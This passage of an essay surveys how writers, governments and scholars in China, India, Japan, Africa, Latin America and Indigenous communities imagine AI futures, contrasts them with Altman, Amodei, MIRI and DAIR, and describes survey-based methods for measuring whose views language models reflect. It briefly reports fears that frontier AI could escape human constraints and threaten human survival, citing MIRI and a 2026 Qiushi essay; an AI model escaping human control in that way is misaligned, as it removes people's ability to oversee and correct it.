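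But Altman and Amodei organise their essays around the arrival of superhuman AI, which Lantta's chatbots mostly left out. Harmony with nature was a common theme in the chatbots' preferable futures. Altman says people will still swim in lakes, but Amodei treats nature mainly as a climate problem for better technology to solve. ChatGPT's world ruled by corporations would be out of place in either essay and is closer to what critical scholars fear, though ChatGPT didn't say which corporations had taken over or what anyone could do about it.

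The models don't repeat MIRI's position either. Their answers, like MIRI's, attribute extinction to loss of control, but their typical estimate of the risk is 10%, while MIRI considers catastrophe almost certain unless governments act.

### Similar themes from different sources

A shared theme doesn't prove that one text came from another. Lantta collected the chatbots' answers in January 2025, five months before Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, so the answers can't have drawn on that essay. The two essays from autumn 2024 were probably also published too late to be in the training data of most of the models Lantta used. Altman, Amodei and the chatbots may all have drawn on older writing, including fiction. Amodei says he wants to avoid the "baggage" of science fiction, but Barkett notes that he ends his essay by discussing a novel by the Scottish science fiction writer Iain M.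 Banks.

Some of the six features are also common outside English-language writing. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a 2022 study in which Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared government documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they wanted different things from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves find that Brazil's strategy treats AI as a precondition for economic progress. So a model that describes AI as unstoppable and good for growth could have learned to do so from official documents in several languages.

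The features that models most clearly share with Altman and Amodei also appear in many other writers' work. Models rarely bring up the threshold of superintelligence or the loss of control over it unprompted, although these ideas have a more particular history that runs through Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. Both patterns weaken the case for English-language influence.

Kauk's survey doesn't solve the problem, because its question came from the same debate. The question was about the "disempowerment" of the human species, and MIRI uses the same vocabulary when it warns that superintelligence will "disempower and wipe out humanity". In this wording, humanity is a single actor that can lose its power all at once. A model that continues in those terms will probably sound like the people who use them. If researchers at DAIR had written the survey, they might have asked which communities AI harms now,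 who profits, and whether anyone should build the system at all, and the same models might then have sounded like critical scholars.

The writers also disagree too much for "English-language writing" to count as a single source. Andreessen regards people who worry about extinction or ethics as opponents of progress. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger TheZvi responded to Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* by objecting that "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". If researchers match hopeful answers to Andreessen, fearful ones to MIRI and any mention of inequality to DAIR, no answer could count against the claim that models reproduce this debate.

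To make a testable claim, one has to name a single strand and specify which answers would contradict the claim. For example, one could claim that models' open-ended answers resemble the executives' optimism more than DAIR's criticism. Lantta's results fit that claim, except that superintelligence is missing from them. If the claim holds for newer models, their default answers also leave out much of what people write in English, including the argument that a community may examine an AI system and decide not to use it.

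## How have people in China, India and Japan imagined a future with AI?

People in China, India and Japan have imagined AI as a servant, a companion, an engine of national growth and, recently in Chinese official writing, a possible threat to human survival. None of the three countries has a single outlook. Their writers and engineers have also borrowed much from the English-speaking world, which makes it harder to tell whose imagined future a model is reproducing.

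*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, collects research on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. Four of its 25 chapters are mainly about China, one is about Japan and one is about India. The book tries to look beyond Hollywood's portrayals of AI, but it appeared in English, and the funders of the project behind it included the ethics unit of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

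### Chinese stories about robots

China's best-known ancient story about a humanlike robot is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic. A craftsman called Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that sings and dances so convincingly that the king takes it for a man. When it flirts with the royal concubines, the king is furious and wants to have Yan Shi executed, so Yan Shi takes the figure apart to show him that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. Noema follows the tradition that the philosopher Lie Yukou wrote the book in the fifth century BCE, while The World of Chinese (2025) dates it to the third century CE. The later date fits the Chinese scholar Ji Xianlin's argument that the *Liezi* took this story from an Indian Buddhist text.

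Modern Chinese science fiction borrowed from America early on. In the 1940s, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024) finds the principles of cybernetics in Chinese children's stories of the early 1960s. In "Brain Broadcasting Station" (1963), by Cai Jingfeng and Zhao Shizhou, information flows freely between people and machines. Xiao Jianheng mentions cybernetics by name in a story about a robot dog.

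Wu Yan, who studies Chinese science fiction, told a workshop at the Berggruen Institute that early Chinese stories tended to show robots and computers as educational, obedient servants. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, writers were supposed to teach natural science, so these portrayals may reflect the genre's purpose as much as any national attitude to machines. The Cultural Revolution wiped the genre out, and when it returned in the late 1970s, some authors trusted machines less. In a story by Wei Yahua from the early 1980s, a man marries a perfectly obedient robot and comes to ruin because she never refuses him anything. People now have a similar worry about chatbots that agree with their users too readily.

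*Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) examines two recent stories, including "Goodnight, Melancholy" by Xia Jia. In it, a depressed woman lives with small robots that help her cope, and her story alternates with imagined conversations between the English mathematician Alan Turing and a machine. A model that drew on this story might well produce text that sounds English, because Turing is one of the two main characters.

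### Chinese philosophers and the danger of AI

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, gives the best-known account of why AI might seem less frightening in China. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above the rest of the universe. In classical Chinese thought, people live between heaven and earth and flourish by following the laws of nature. Daoism is full of immortals, so AI could be "just another form of super-being", and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have considered treating AIs as companions or friends. The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, teaches that change is the normal state of things. Song adds that all three traditions start from self-cultivation, so many philosophers think people can't build a moral AI until they have improved themselves.

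According to Song, many of these philosophers still worry about human autonomy and the loss of purpose. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after elderly parents threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Xia Jia wrote a more hopeful story about the same problem, "Tongtong's Summer", in which a student remotely operates a robot to care for a girl's grandfather, who then learns to operate one himself so that he can keep a friend company.

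Song also mentions, but only in passing, a simpler explanation for the calm. Many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will ever exceed human intelligence, so they have little reason to fear superintelligence, whether or not Daoism influences them.

An essay in Big Think disputes the idea of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI, pointing out that Song relies on schools whose early members often criticized machines. In a famous story from the *Zhuangzi*, one of the main Daoist texts, a disciple of Confucius sees a gardener carrying water by hand and recommends a labor-saving lever. The gardener knows about the lever but would be ashamed to use it, because he believes that people who rely on machines develop a machine-like heart. His reply is a clear statement of the right to refuse a technology, made more than two thousand years before the critical AI scholars. Chinese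 tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) also provoked fears of destruction beyond human control, according to *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*.

Living Chinese philosophers also disagree about AI. Zhao Tingyang published *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, and Zhou's review of the book describes Zhao's concern that a self-conscious superintelligence would be a crisis for human existence. If a model's answer is that AI is part of a harmonious whole in Chinese thought, it reproduces one side of this disagreement, and that side is easy to find in English.

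### Development and loss of control in Chinese official writing

The Chinese government mostly presents AI as a tool to use throughout the economy. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030 and an "intelligent society" by 2035. In January 2025, the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* had illustrated the idea on its front page with an infinity symbol above a miniature city, surrounded by icons of the sectors that AI would transform, including doctors at a computer (China Media Project, 2025). Altman and Amodei also promise abundance, but they expect it to come mainly from companies and markets, whereas in the Chinese government's vision the state decides where AI should go.

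This vision has industrial roots. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* traces Chinese AI to assembly lines in the country's northeast and to hopes for intelligent steel furnaces. When the United States tightened export controls in 1991, a car plant lost its supply of American automated vehicles and asked a state institute in Shenyang for help. Robots are still a matter of national pride. Nathaniel Isaacson, who studies Chinese popular culture, told Domino Theory that he sees the robot dance at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, a hugely popular television show, as a political performance.

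In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much darker passage. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished the part containing this warning as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

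The British mathematician I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has therefore appeared in a Chinese party journal, along with a fear very close to MIRI's. A language model's warning about an intelligence explosion could now come from either a Western or a Chinese source. But Qing Yuan gives the warning only one sentence in a long essay, after discussing deepfakes, AI-run attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

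MIRI's remedy is an international halt, while Qing Yuan wants countries to go on developing AI and keep it under human control. Qing Yuan argues that richer countries should supply poorer ones with computing power and training, so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice", and that each state should be free to choose the regulation that suits it. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan also attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. Qing Yuan ends the essay by comparing AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand *li* (about 500 km) in a day, and says that humanity has to learn to ride it.

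Other officials have different priorities. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a "comprehensive security barrier" and "healthy and orderly development", as Hengesbaugh reports in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Views vary even more outside government. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, studied people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in China, the United States and Germany, and found competing visions within each country.

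### Servants, minds and public services in India

The Indian chapter in *Imagining AI* is about the science fiction that the Bengali film director Satyajit Ray wrote for young readers. Many of the stories are about Professor Shonku, an inventor in the small town of Giridih. In one, Shonku builds a robot called Robu for a few hundred rupees and takes it to Germany, where Robu exposes a European scientist as a dangerous robot that has locked up its own maker.

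In "Anukul" (1986), a middle-class man hires a robot servant for his home from an agency, which warns him never to hit it. When a visiting uncle hits it, the robot kills him with an electric shock, and the man inherits the uncle's money. This future is hard to classify as hopeful or fearful. The story depends on how people treat their servants, a question that hardly arises in Altman's or Amodei's essays, which describe AI doing work but not people living with it. An essay in India Today also draws on everyday life, suggesting that so many ancient cultures had myths about automata because people have always found other people annoying and wished that work could get done without them.

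Indian philosophy also contains rival views of what an artificial mind could be. The Samkhya school treats intellect as a product of matter and consciousness as entirely separate, so a follower could accept that a machine reasons better than any human and still deny that it is conscious. The materialist Carvaka school held that consciousness arises from the right mixture of physical elements, much as fermentation gives a drink its power to intoxicate. On that view, a machine might be conscious. Neither school had AI in mind, so these are modern applications of their ideas. But they separate intelligence from consciousness more sharply than much current writing about AI does.

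The Indian government presents AI mainly as a means of development. A 2018 strategy by NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, used the slogan "AI for All" and focused on areas such as health, farming and education. NITI Aayog also proposed that India become an "AI garage" where companies could develop solutions that would suit other developing countries. The plan relies on digital public infrastructure, shared systems for identity, payments and data that both the state and private companies can build on. The best known is Aadhaar, which gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and irises. In the ideal version of this future, a farmer asks a question aloud in her own language and an AI system finds the benefit she is entitled to.

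Critics of such systems mostly accept that the state should feed people, but they object to making food depend on automated checks that hungry people can't contest. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera found that fingerprint checks were keeping some poor households in Jharkhand from their food rations. In Telangana, an automated system that matched records from different databases cancelled the ration cards of eligible families, in one case apparently because it wrongly matched a poor man to a car owner with a similar name.

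Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024) covers India and four other countries and describes how governments and companies shape what the public regards as normal or inevitable, such as surveillance and automated decisions. A model trained only on the official Indian vision would leave out much of the Indian debate.

### Companion robots in Japan

Friendly robots that live with people are the most familiar Japanese image of the future. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. Astro Boy goes on to protect humans, though many of them treat robots badly. A real example is LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels that has roughly the weight and warmth of a human baby and ranks people by how much affection they show it (White and Katsuno, *Artificial emotional intelligence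 beyond East and West*, 2022). Some owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, have held temple funerals for their robots, and Anthropology News reports that a former Sony executive spoke at one.

People often attribute all this to Shinto, the Japanese religion in which objects can have spirits. Šabanović (2014) argues in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that government, companies and engineers have done much to create the tradition they appeal to. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which had over 22 million visitors, the organisers displayed *karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the 17th to 19th centuries, as the ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had been largely forgotten until the 1960s, when they became useful evidence against the claim that Japan only copied foreign technology. In the 1930s, popular pictures showed robots as threatening machines from abroad.

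Šabanović's best example is PARO, a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use as therapy for elderly residents. Each PARO comes with a birth certificate, styled like a Japanese family register, that names Nanto City as its birthplace. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, compares its production to the region's traditional crafts, and the factory stands on the site of an old silk plant. Šabanović interviewed roboticists in English, and they knew the study compared Japan with the United States, so they may have exaggerated their Japaneseness for a foreign visitor. Šabanović acknowledges this possibility but found the same appeals to culture in publications and during months of observation.

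White and Katsuno note that the Japanese word *kokoro* means both heart and mind, and that Japanese researchers have long thought intelligence needs feelings and a body. This suggests a future quite unlike Amodei's, in which millions of copies of a bodiless intelligence do research. Yet several Japanese robots, including AIBO and SoftBank's Pepper, rely on the American psychologist Paul Ekman's model of six basic emotions. White and Katsuno warn against replacing one universal theory with an equally simple contrast between East and West.

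Not all Japanese artists and members of the public want robot companions either. Masamune Shirow's comic *The Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989, features a program that comes to life on the network, demands political asylum and merges with a cyborg policewoman. Some people in Japan find official visions of intimate life with robots creepy, according to CaMP Anthropology's interview with the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson. Foreigners have also helped perpetuate the cliché. *AI imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) discusses how Western fantasies about technology treat Asia as an exotic "Other". A model that answers a question about Japan with cute robots and Shinto spirits may have learned this from Western writing about Japan.

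### Hopes and fears in four countries' newspapers

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compares newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. The researchers labelled articles with codes based on Cave and Dihal's list of paired hopes and fears. For example, the list pairs a life of ease with the fear of becoming obsolete, and military dominance with the fear of a machine uprising. The researchers also used topic modelling, in which a computer groups words that tend to occur together.

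British and American newspapers were more dystopian and emphasised lost jobs and misinformation. Chinese and Indian newspapers were more utopian and emphasised technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. But both hopes and fears appeared in all four countries, and the newspapers tended to treat technology itself as the source of salvation or ruin. A global study of headlines, which *The guarded engagement loop* cites, found a similar but modest difference. Most headlines about AI were neutral, and outlets in richer countries framed it negatively more often, in about 24% of headlines.

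The newspaper comparison is good evidence that the balance of hope and fear differs between these countries' media. It is weaker evidence of how their people imagine the future, especially in China, where the Party supervises the press. The codes are also biased, because Cave and Dihal based them mainly on works familiar in the English-speaking West. Researchers who use them can count how often hopes for ease or dominance appear in Indian articles, but may miss hopes the codes don't cover, such as public services that work in one's own language.

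### A Chinese writer's Indian future, published in English

*AI 2041* (2021) shows that a book's origin may reveal little about whose future it depicts. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote it with the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, and it came out in English before Chinese. Its first story, "The Golden Elephant", is set in Mumbai, where a family joins an insurance scheme whose AI adjusts their premium based on how they behave. When the teenage daughter grows close to a boy from a caste once called untouchable, the premium goes up. Nobody has explicitly taught the AI about caste, but it has learned from data that the relationship could harm her prospects.

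If a model produced this plot, a reader could recognise it fairly easily and reasonably call it an Indian problem seen by a Chinese novelist. General features such as economic growth, friendly robots or even loss of control would reveal much less, because they all appear on both sides of the supposed divide. A researcher trying to find these traditions in a model's answers would do better to look for details such as a son who feels ashamed that a robot is caring for his father, a government that insists on its own path to development, or a family that can't get its rice because a scanner doesn't recognise a fingerprint.

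## How have Africans, Latin Americans and Indigenous peoples imagined a future with AI?

Many African, Latin American and Indigenous writers, like the Indian critics of automated ration checks, worry more about who controls AI than about AI escaping human control. Their hopes vary more than their fears. Some want AI to make their countries rich or to work in their languages, and a few would consider treating it as a relative. Much of the relevant fiction and philosophy is not mainly about AI, so applying it to AI takes some interpretation.

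### Afrofuturism and Africanfuturism

Afrofuturism is an American term, though people often apply it to any science fiction by Black authors. According to Strange Horizons, it comes from "Black to the Future", in which the critic Mark Dery interviewed the novelist Samuel Delany, the musician Greg Tate and the cultural critic Tricia Rose. New Lines Magazine's *The Rise of a Distinctly African Speculative Fiction* reports that Africans tended to see Afrofuturism as about African American concerns, and that some African writers began distancing themselves from the label in late 2019.

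The Nigerian American novelist Nnedi Okorafor prefers the term "Africanfuturism" to "Afrofuturism". University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Slow Digest* quotes her definition of it as science fiction "rooted first and foremost in Africa" that tends to be optimistic and focuses more on what can happen than on what could have been. *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts how she illustrates the difference with Wakanda, the technologically advanced African kingdom in the film *Black Panther*. Wakanda builds its first outpost in Oakland, California, in an Afrofuturist story and in a neighbouring African country in an Africanfuturist one. By this definition, a chatbot that describes Africa's future as a bigger Wakanda may be drawing mostly on Hollywood films.

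In Okorafor's story "Mother of Invention" (2018), a smart home in a future Nigeria protects its pregnant owner from a pollen storm that could kill her. Her family and neighbours have shunned her, so she relies on the house for care. *Pumzi*, a short film by the Kenyan director Wanuri Kahiu, is darker. In a sealed city that survives on recycled water, a computer tells people to take drugs that suppress their dreams, and the heroine escapes to plant a seedling in the desert. Both works centre on an African woman, and neither includes a moment when AI surpasses humanity. In both, survival depends on the natural world as well as on machines.

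### Ubuntu and relational personhood

Ubuntu is a philosophy from southern Africa, summed up in the well-known saying that a person is a person through other people. The researcher Sabelo Mhlambi has done much to bring it into debates about AI. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, he argues that Western thought made rationality the measure of a person, and that this standard helped to justify excluding people by race and sex. AI developers then tried to build rationality into machines, using data from societies shaped by those exclusions.

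Under Ubuntu, personhood depends on how people treat their community. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, writes that Mhlambi believes people can lose personhood by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and can regain it. Someone who has lost it is still biologically human but no longer a person in the moral sense.

Mhlambi judges AI by the same three standards. Predictive policing, for example, takes away people's privacy and treats them as data points separate from their community, which harms their dignity and weakens the community. Greater accuracy would not solve this. In a good future, AI would strengthen relationships, and everyone it affects would have a say in building it. Mhlambi accepts that such a process is "always going to be slow" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020), whereas Altman and Amodei expect AI to transform the world within years.

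If personhood depends on relationships, a community that can withdraw it can also wrong people it has cast out, such as the woman in "Mother of Invention". Long before the current debate about AI, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye argued that strongly communal accounts of personhood leave too little room for individual rights. Relational accounts may also give machines a moral status that other theories deny them. Jecker and two co-authors argue that an African relational view captures truths about the moral standing of social robots that many Western theories miss.

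Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that companies' motives for adopting AI may directly conflict with communal relationships and human dignity. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticizes many texts for praising care, solidarity and harmony without showing how Ubuntu would lead to different institutions or a different response to the economics of AI. Recent African AI policies rarely mention Ubuntu. A chatbot's answer that Ubuntu teaches "shared responsibility" would therefore resemble much of the published literature, but omit Mhlambi's more demanding claim that a system can work well and still violate someone's personhood.

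### Leapfrogging, extraction and six other frames

African policy debates include many futures besides those based on Ubuntu. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026) identifies eight ways of framing AI on the continent.

| Frame | Main hope or demand | Who is at the centre | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | AI lets Africa skip stages of industrialisation | Government planners | Debt, dependence, unequal ownership |
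| Vulnerability | Protection from surveillance, bias and exclusion | People AI may harm | Africans who shape technology |
| Anti-colonial | An end to the extraction of data, labour and minerals | Dispossessed workers and communities | Differences within Africa, room to negotiate |
| Sovereignty | African control of infrastructure and rules | The state | Reliance on foreign suppliers, states that fail their people |
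| Ubuntu | Dignity and solidarity | The person in a community | Power over money and infrastructure |
| Linguistic justice | AI that works in languages such as Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu | Speakers of those languages | Who owns the systems |
| Market pragmatist | Shared rules that attract trade and investment | Investors, companies, regulators | Labour, democratic accountability |
| Frugal innovator | Tools for cheap devices that work offline | Local builders | The need for public investment |

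The African Union's AI strategy uses the renaissance frame, better known as leapfrogging. The strategy resembles Amodei's "dream scenario" of very fast growth in sub-Saharan Africa, except that African governments do the planning. The anti-colonial frame starts from the fact that Africans already work in the AI industry. The Global Center on AI Governance cites Congolese children who mine minerals for digital devices and Kenyans who moderate content. It argues that the problem is less that Africans are excluded than that they are stuck with the industry's dull, badly paid and often harmful jobs.

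None of the eight frames is about a superintelligence that escapes its makers. The sovereignty frame is also about losing control, but in it African states lose control to foreign cloud companies, consultants and model developers. The Africa Is a Country essay doesn't count how often each frame appears, so it can't show which is most common. It also notes that the frames overlap in practice. Advocates of open markets, for instance, rely on the optimism of the renaissance frame.

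The Global Center on AI Governance questions the goal of catching up. It traces that goal to US president Harry Truman, who after the Second World War described much of the world as underdeveloped and prescribed more production and more Western science. It sees the race to AGI as continuing along that single path. It also disputes the usual measure of intelligence. In Zambia and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, being intelligent includes being responsible for other people, so an AI that surpassed every scientist but isolated people and damaged the environment would still be unintelligent in an important sense.

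The Global Center treats AGI as existing mainly in companies' stories, which is too dismissive given recent progress. But its question about what counts as intelligence matters more if AGI is close. The Global Center also concedes, citing the scholar Sally Matthews, that many Africans want materially comfortable lives and that critics of development must take this wish seriously.

### Latin American alternatives to growth and dependency

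Latin American critics of development call their alternative *buen vivir*, or "living well". It draws on Indigenous ideas from the Andes, such as *sumak kawsay* in the Kichwa language. Ecuador made it a constitutional goal in 2008 and gave nature legal rights, and Bolivia included a related principle in its 2009 constitution. In a good future, as *buen vivir* describes it, communities live in balance with the nature around them, and economic growth is at most a means to that end.

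Buen vivir requires people to ask how much is enough and where the water and minerals will come from. It therefore conflicts with Altman's hope for "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy, though it is not a theory of AI. Ecuador and Bolivia wrote buen vivir into their constitutions but found it harder to follow, and both went on relying on oil, gas or mining. In Chile, residents of Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago, raised similar questions when they opposed a Google data centre that would have used local groundwater during a long drought. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google agreed to redesign it.

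Chile had earlier produced one of the most ambitious plans for computers in public life. From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's socialist government worked with the British cybernetician Stafford Beer on Project Cybersyn, a network that would help manage state-owned industry. Eden Medina tells its history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Software compared factories' production figures with planners' expectations and was supposed to alert the factory to a discrepancy first, and higher officials only if it continued, while people made the decisions. The military coup of 1973 ended the project. In Jorge Baradit's novel *Synco* (2008), the coup fails and the network succeeds, but the resulting cybernetic state turns out to be sinister.

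Samanta Schweblin, an Argentine novelist, imagines a more intimate technology in *Kentukis* (2018), translated as *Little Eyes*. People buy furry robot pets on wheels, and a stranger somewhere in the world steers each one and watches through it. A boy in Guatemala steers one in Norway to look for snow. The robots seem alive only because people control them, and AI products that depend on hidden human labour also seem alive partly because of the people behind them.

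Latin American research on data builds on an older economic argument. In the mid-20th century, the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods tend to fall behind, because their exports lose value relative to their imports. A country can repeat this pattern by supplying data and lithium and then paying for AI services from abroad. In *Data Epistemologies, the Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019), Paola Ricaurte adds that dependence affects knowledge, since societies that treat data as the best way to understand the world push other ways of knowing aside. One response is to build regional technology, such as Latam-GPT, a language model project led by Chile's national AI centre.

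Other researchers ask whether some systems should exist at all. In 2018, the governor of Salta, a province of Argentina, said that a system developed with Microsoft could identify girls who were 86% "predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found flaws in the method that exaggerated its accuracy. Joana Varon, from Brazil, and Paz Peña, from Chile, discuss the system in their feminist critique of AI and argue that consent means little when people can't realistically refuse. Their position is close to DAIR's in the United States, but their example concerns poor girls in Salta who would have to refuse their own government.

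### Machines as possible kin

For some Indigenous writers, a good future would include respectful relationships with machines. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) starts from the belief, common to many Indigenous peoples, that humans are not the height or centre of creation, and that their relatives can include animals, plants, wind and stones. It draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to explore whether AI could also be kin and what that would require. The four authors stress that they don't speak for their communities, let alone for all Indigenous peoples.

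Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, proposes calling AI *ʻĀIna*, a play on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. She suggests that people treat AI as they would anything that feeds and supports them. She judges relationships by whether they are *pono*, meaning balanced and beneficial to everyone in them. A relationship with AI as a tool or slave that only makes its developers richer fails that test. She also prefers "multiplicities" to "singularities", so her ideal is many relationships with different machines rather than a single superior mind.

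Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, begins with the materials in computers. Stones are ancestors in Lakota thought, and computers contain minerals, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines, which makes mining part of the ethics of AI. In her account, humans can't create spirits, although a machine might already contain one. This differs from the common science fiction plot in which a machine suddenly becomes conscious or a human inventor gives it life.

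At a dinner party in early 2018, Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, asked a group of mostly Native friends whether they would accept AIs as kin. Most were against it, some vehemently, and one later wrote that AI had already advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". The language keeper Keith Goulet was more open. He immediately worked out which Cree kinship terms would suit a younger or an older AI, but added that he would treat an AI differently from his grandchild, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently.

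Pechawis still thinks that the machines are kin, but he is also afraid of them. He fears anonymous hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations and act on the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples. He writes that he is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity", referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films. Few critics of present harm share his fear of extremely powerful AI, but the AI he fears is obedient, so his view would fit badly into Kauk's survey, where the models usually chose "rogue AI".

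The essay led to two workshops in Hawaii in 2019, and 35 people accepted invitations to them. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) collects the results, which include guidelines, essays, stories and a prototype language app. Contributors came mainly from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, so the collection contains little about Indigenous peoples in Africa or Latin America. The organisers also chose people with a professional interest in technology and Indigenous culture, who may be more hopeful about AI than their communities, as Pechawis's dinner party suggests.

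One theme of the workshops was AI as *skabe*, from an Anishinaabe word for an unobtrusive, respected helper at ceremonies. The participants wanted a middle way between the enslaved machines of *Blade Runner* and the tyrants of *Terminator*. The guidelines would let each community decide, by its own customs, what place an AI should have. They also require developers to answer first to the community, respect its control over its data, and consider the harm done at every stage from mining to disposal. This future is shaped by particular communities in particular places rather than by humanity as a whole.

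The stories in the collection are less harmonious than the guidelines. In Michael Running Wolf's "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", Hawaii has regained its independence, and every visitor must use an AI guide. The state penalises people for speaking languages other than Hawaiian in most public places and uses social credit scores to enforce respect for the culture. Hawaiians rule Hawaii in this future and outsiders have to adapt, though many English-speaking readers would call it a surveillance state. In Lewis's own contribution, young Hawaiians grow up with three AIs. One draws on Hawaiian ideas of land and family, another on the Blackfoot language, and the third on the nervous system of an octopus. The three make decisions together, with none in charge.

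### African news and imported frames

Local writing about AI doesn't always describe futures that local people have imagined. In *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues analysed the language of African online news reports to see how they contribute to hype about AI. According to allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, the reports mostly framed AI as a technical and economic matter, often through Western voices, and lacked Afrocentric terms. They presented AI as a set of tools and solutions, and paid too little attention to jobs, inequality and cultural values.

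DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), a study by the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and a South African research centre, similarly found that some news stories were too positive about AI's potential for development. Others focused on disinformation or on technology companies that extract value from Africa. Both kinds often showed little detailed understanding of how AI affects African countries. Reporters also said editors often resisted stories about AI and technology, possibly because the editors feared for jobs in the media.

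These studies cover journalism, which depends heavily on company announcements and international news, so African writing in general may borrow less than they suggest. They also don't prove that any particular frame came from abroad. A Kenyan journalist can worry about automation without reading about it in a British newspaper. Matthews's point about comfortable lives also applies here, since an African government that promises growth through AI may be using a familiar Western story to express what many of its citizens want.

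Foreign institutions have also supported some of the work that challenges Western ideas. The Canadian and British governments funded the series in which the Global Center on AI Governance criticised development, and a Canadian research institute was the main funder of the workshops in Hawaii. Lewis, Arista and colleagues wrote their essay in English, in reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, who then headed a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model trained only on English text could still learn about machines as kin, and a model trained on a large amount of African news might mostly learn the same story about tools and growth that appears in American business magazines.

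## How can one test whose future a model favours?

Researchers can compare a model's survey answers with those of people in different countries. They can also ask the model open-ended questions about the future and label the themes in its answers, check what those answers leave out, or try to trace an answer to particular training texts. The first three methods can show that a model's answers resemble some people's more than others', or omit things that some people would mention, but only tracing can show why. All four can mislead, sometimes because of something as trivial as the order of the options in a survey question.

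### Comparing survey answers with national opinion

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, developed a widely used version of the survey method. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and an international survey by the Pew Research Center. For each question, they measured how similar the probabilities that a model gave the options were to the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. They then averaged this similarity over all the questions.

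Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's set of shares, and M is the average of the two, then:

similarity = 1 − √( ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M) )

D(P, M) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

D measures how far a distribution is from the average. The score is 1 if the model and the country match exactly and 0 if they have no option in common.

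Suppose a survey asks whether AI will make life better, leave it about the same or make it worse, and a model's answers are distributed (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In country A, people's answers are distributed (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average of the two distributions is (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the two values of D are about 0.0105 and 0.0096, and the square root of their mean is 0.10, so the score is 0.90. In country B, people's answers are distributed (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The values of D are about 0.223 and 0.213, and the square root of their mean is 0.47. The score is therefore 0.53, which means the model's answers are much closer to those of country A.

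The score ignores the order of the options. A model that always answered "better" would score 0 against both a country where everyone said "about the same" and one where everyone said "worse". *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, therefore adds the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order. It also weights the human answers to better represent the population.

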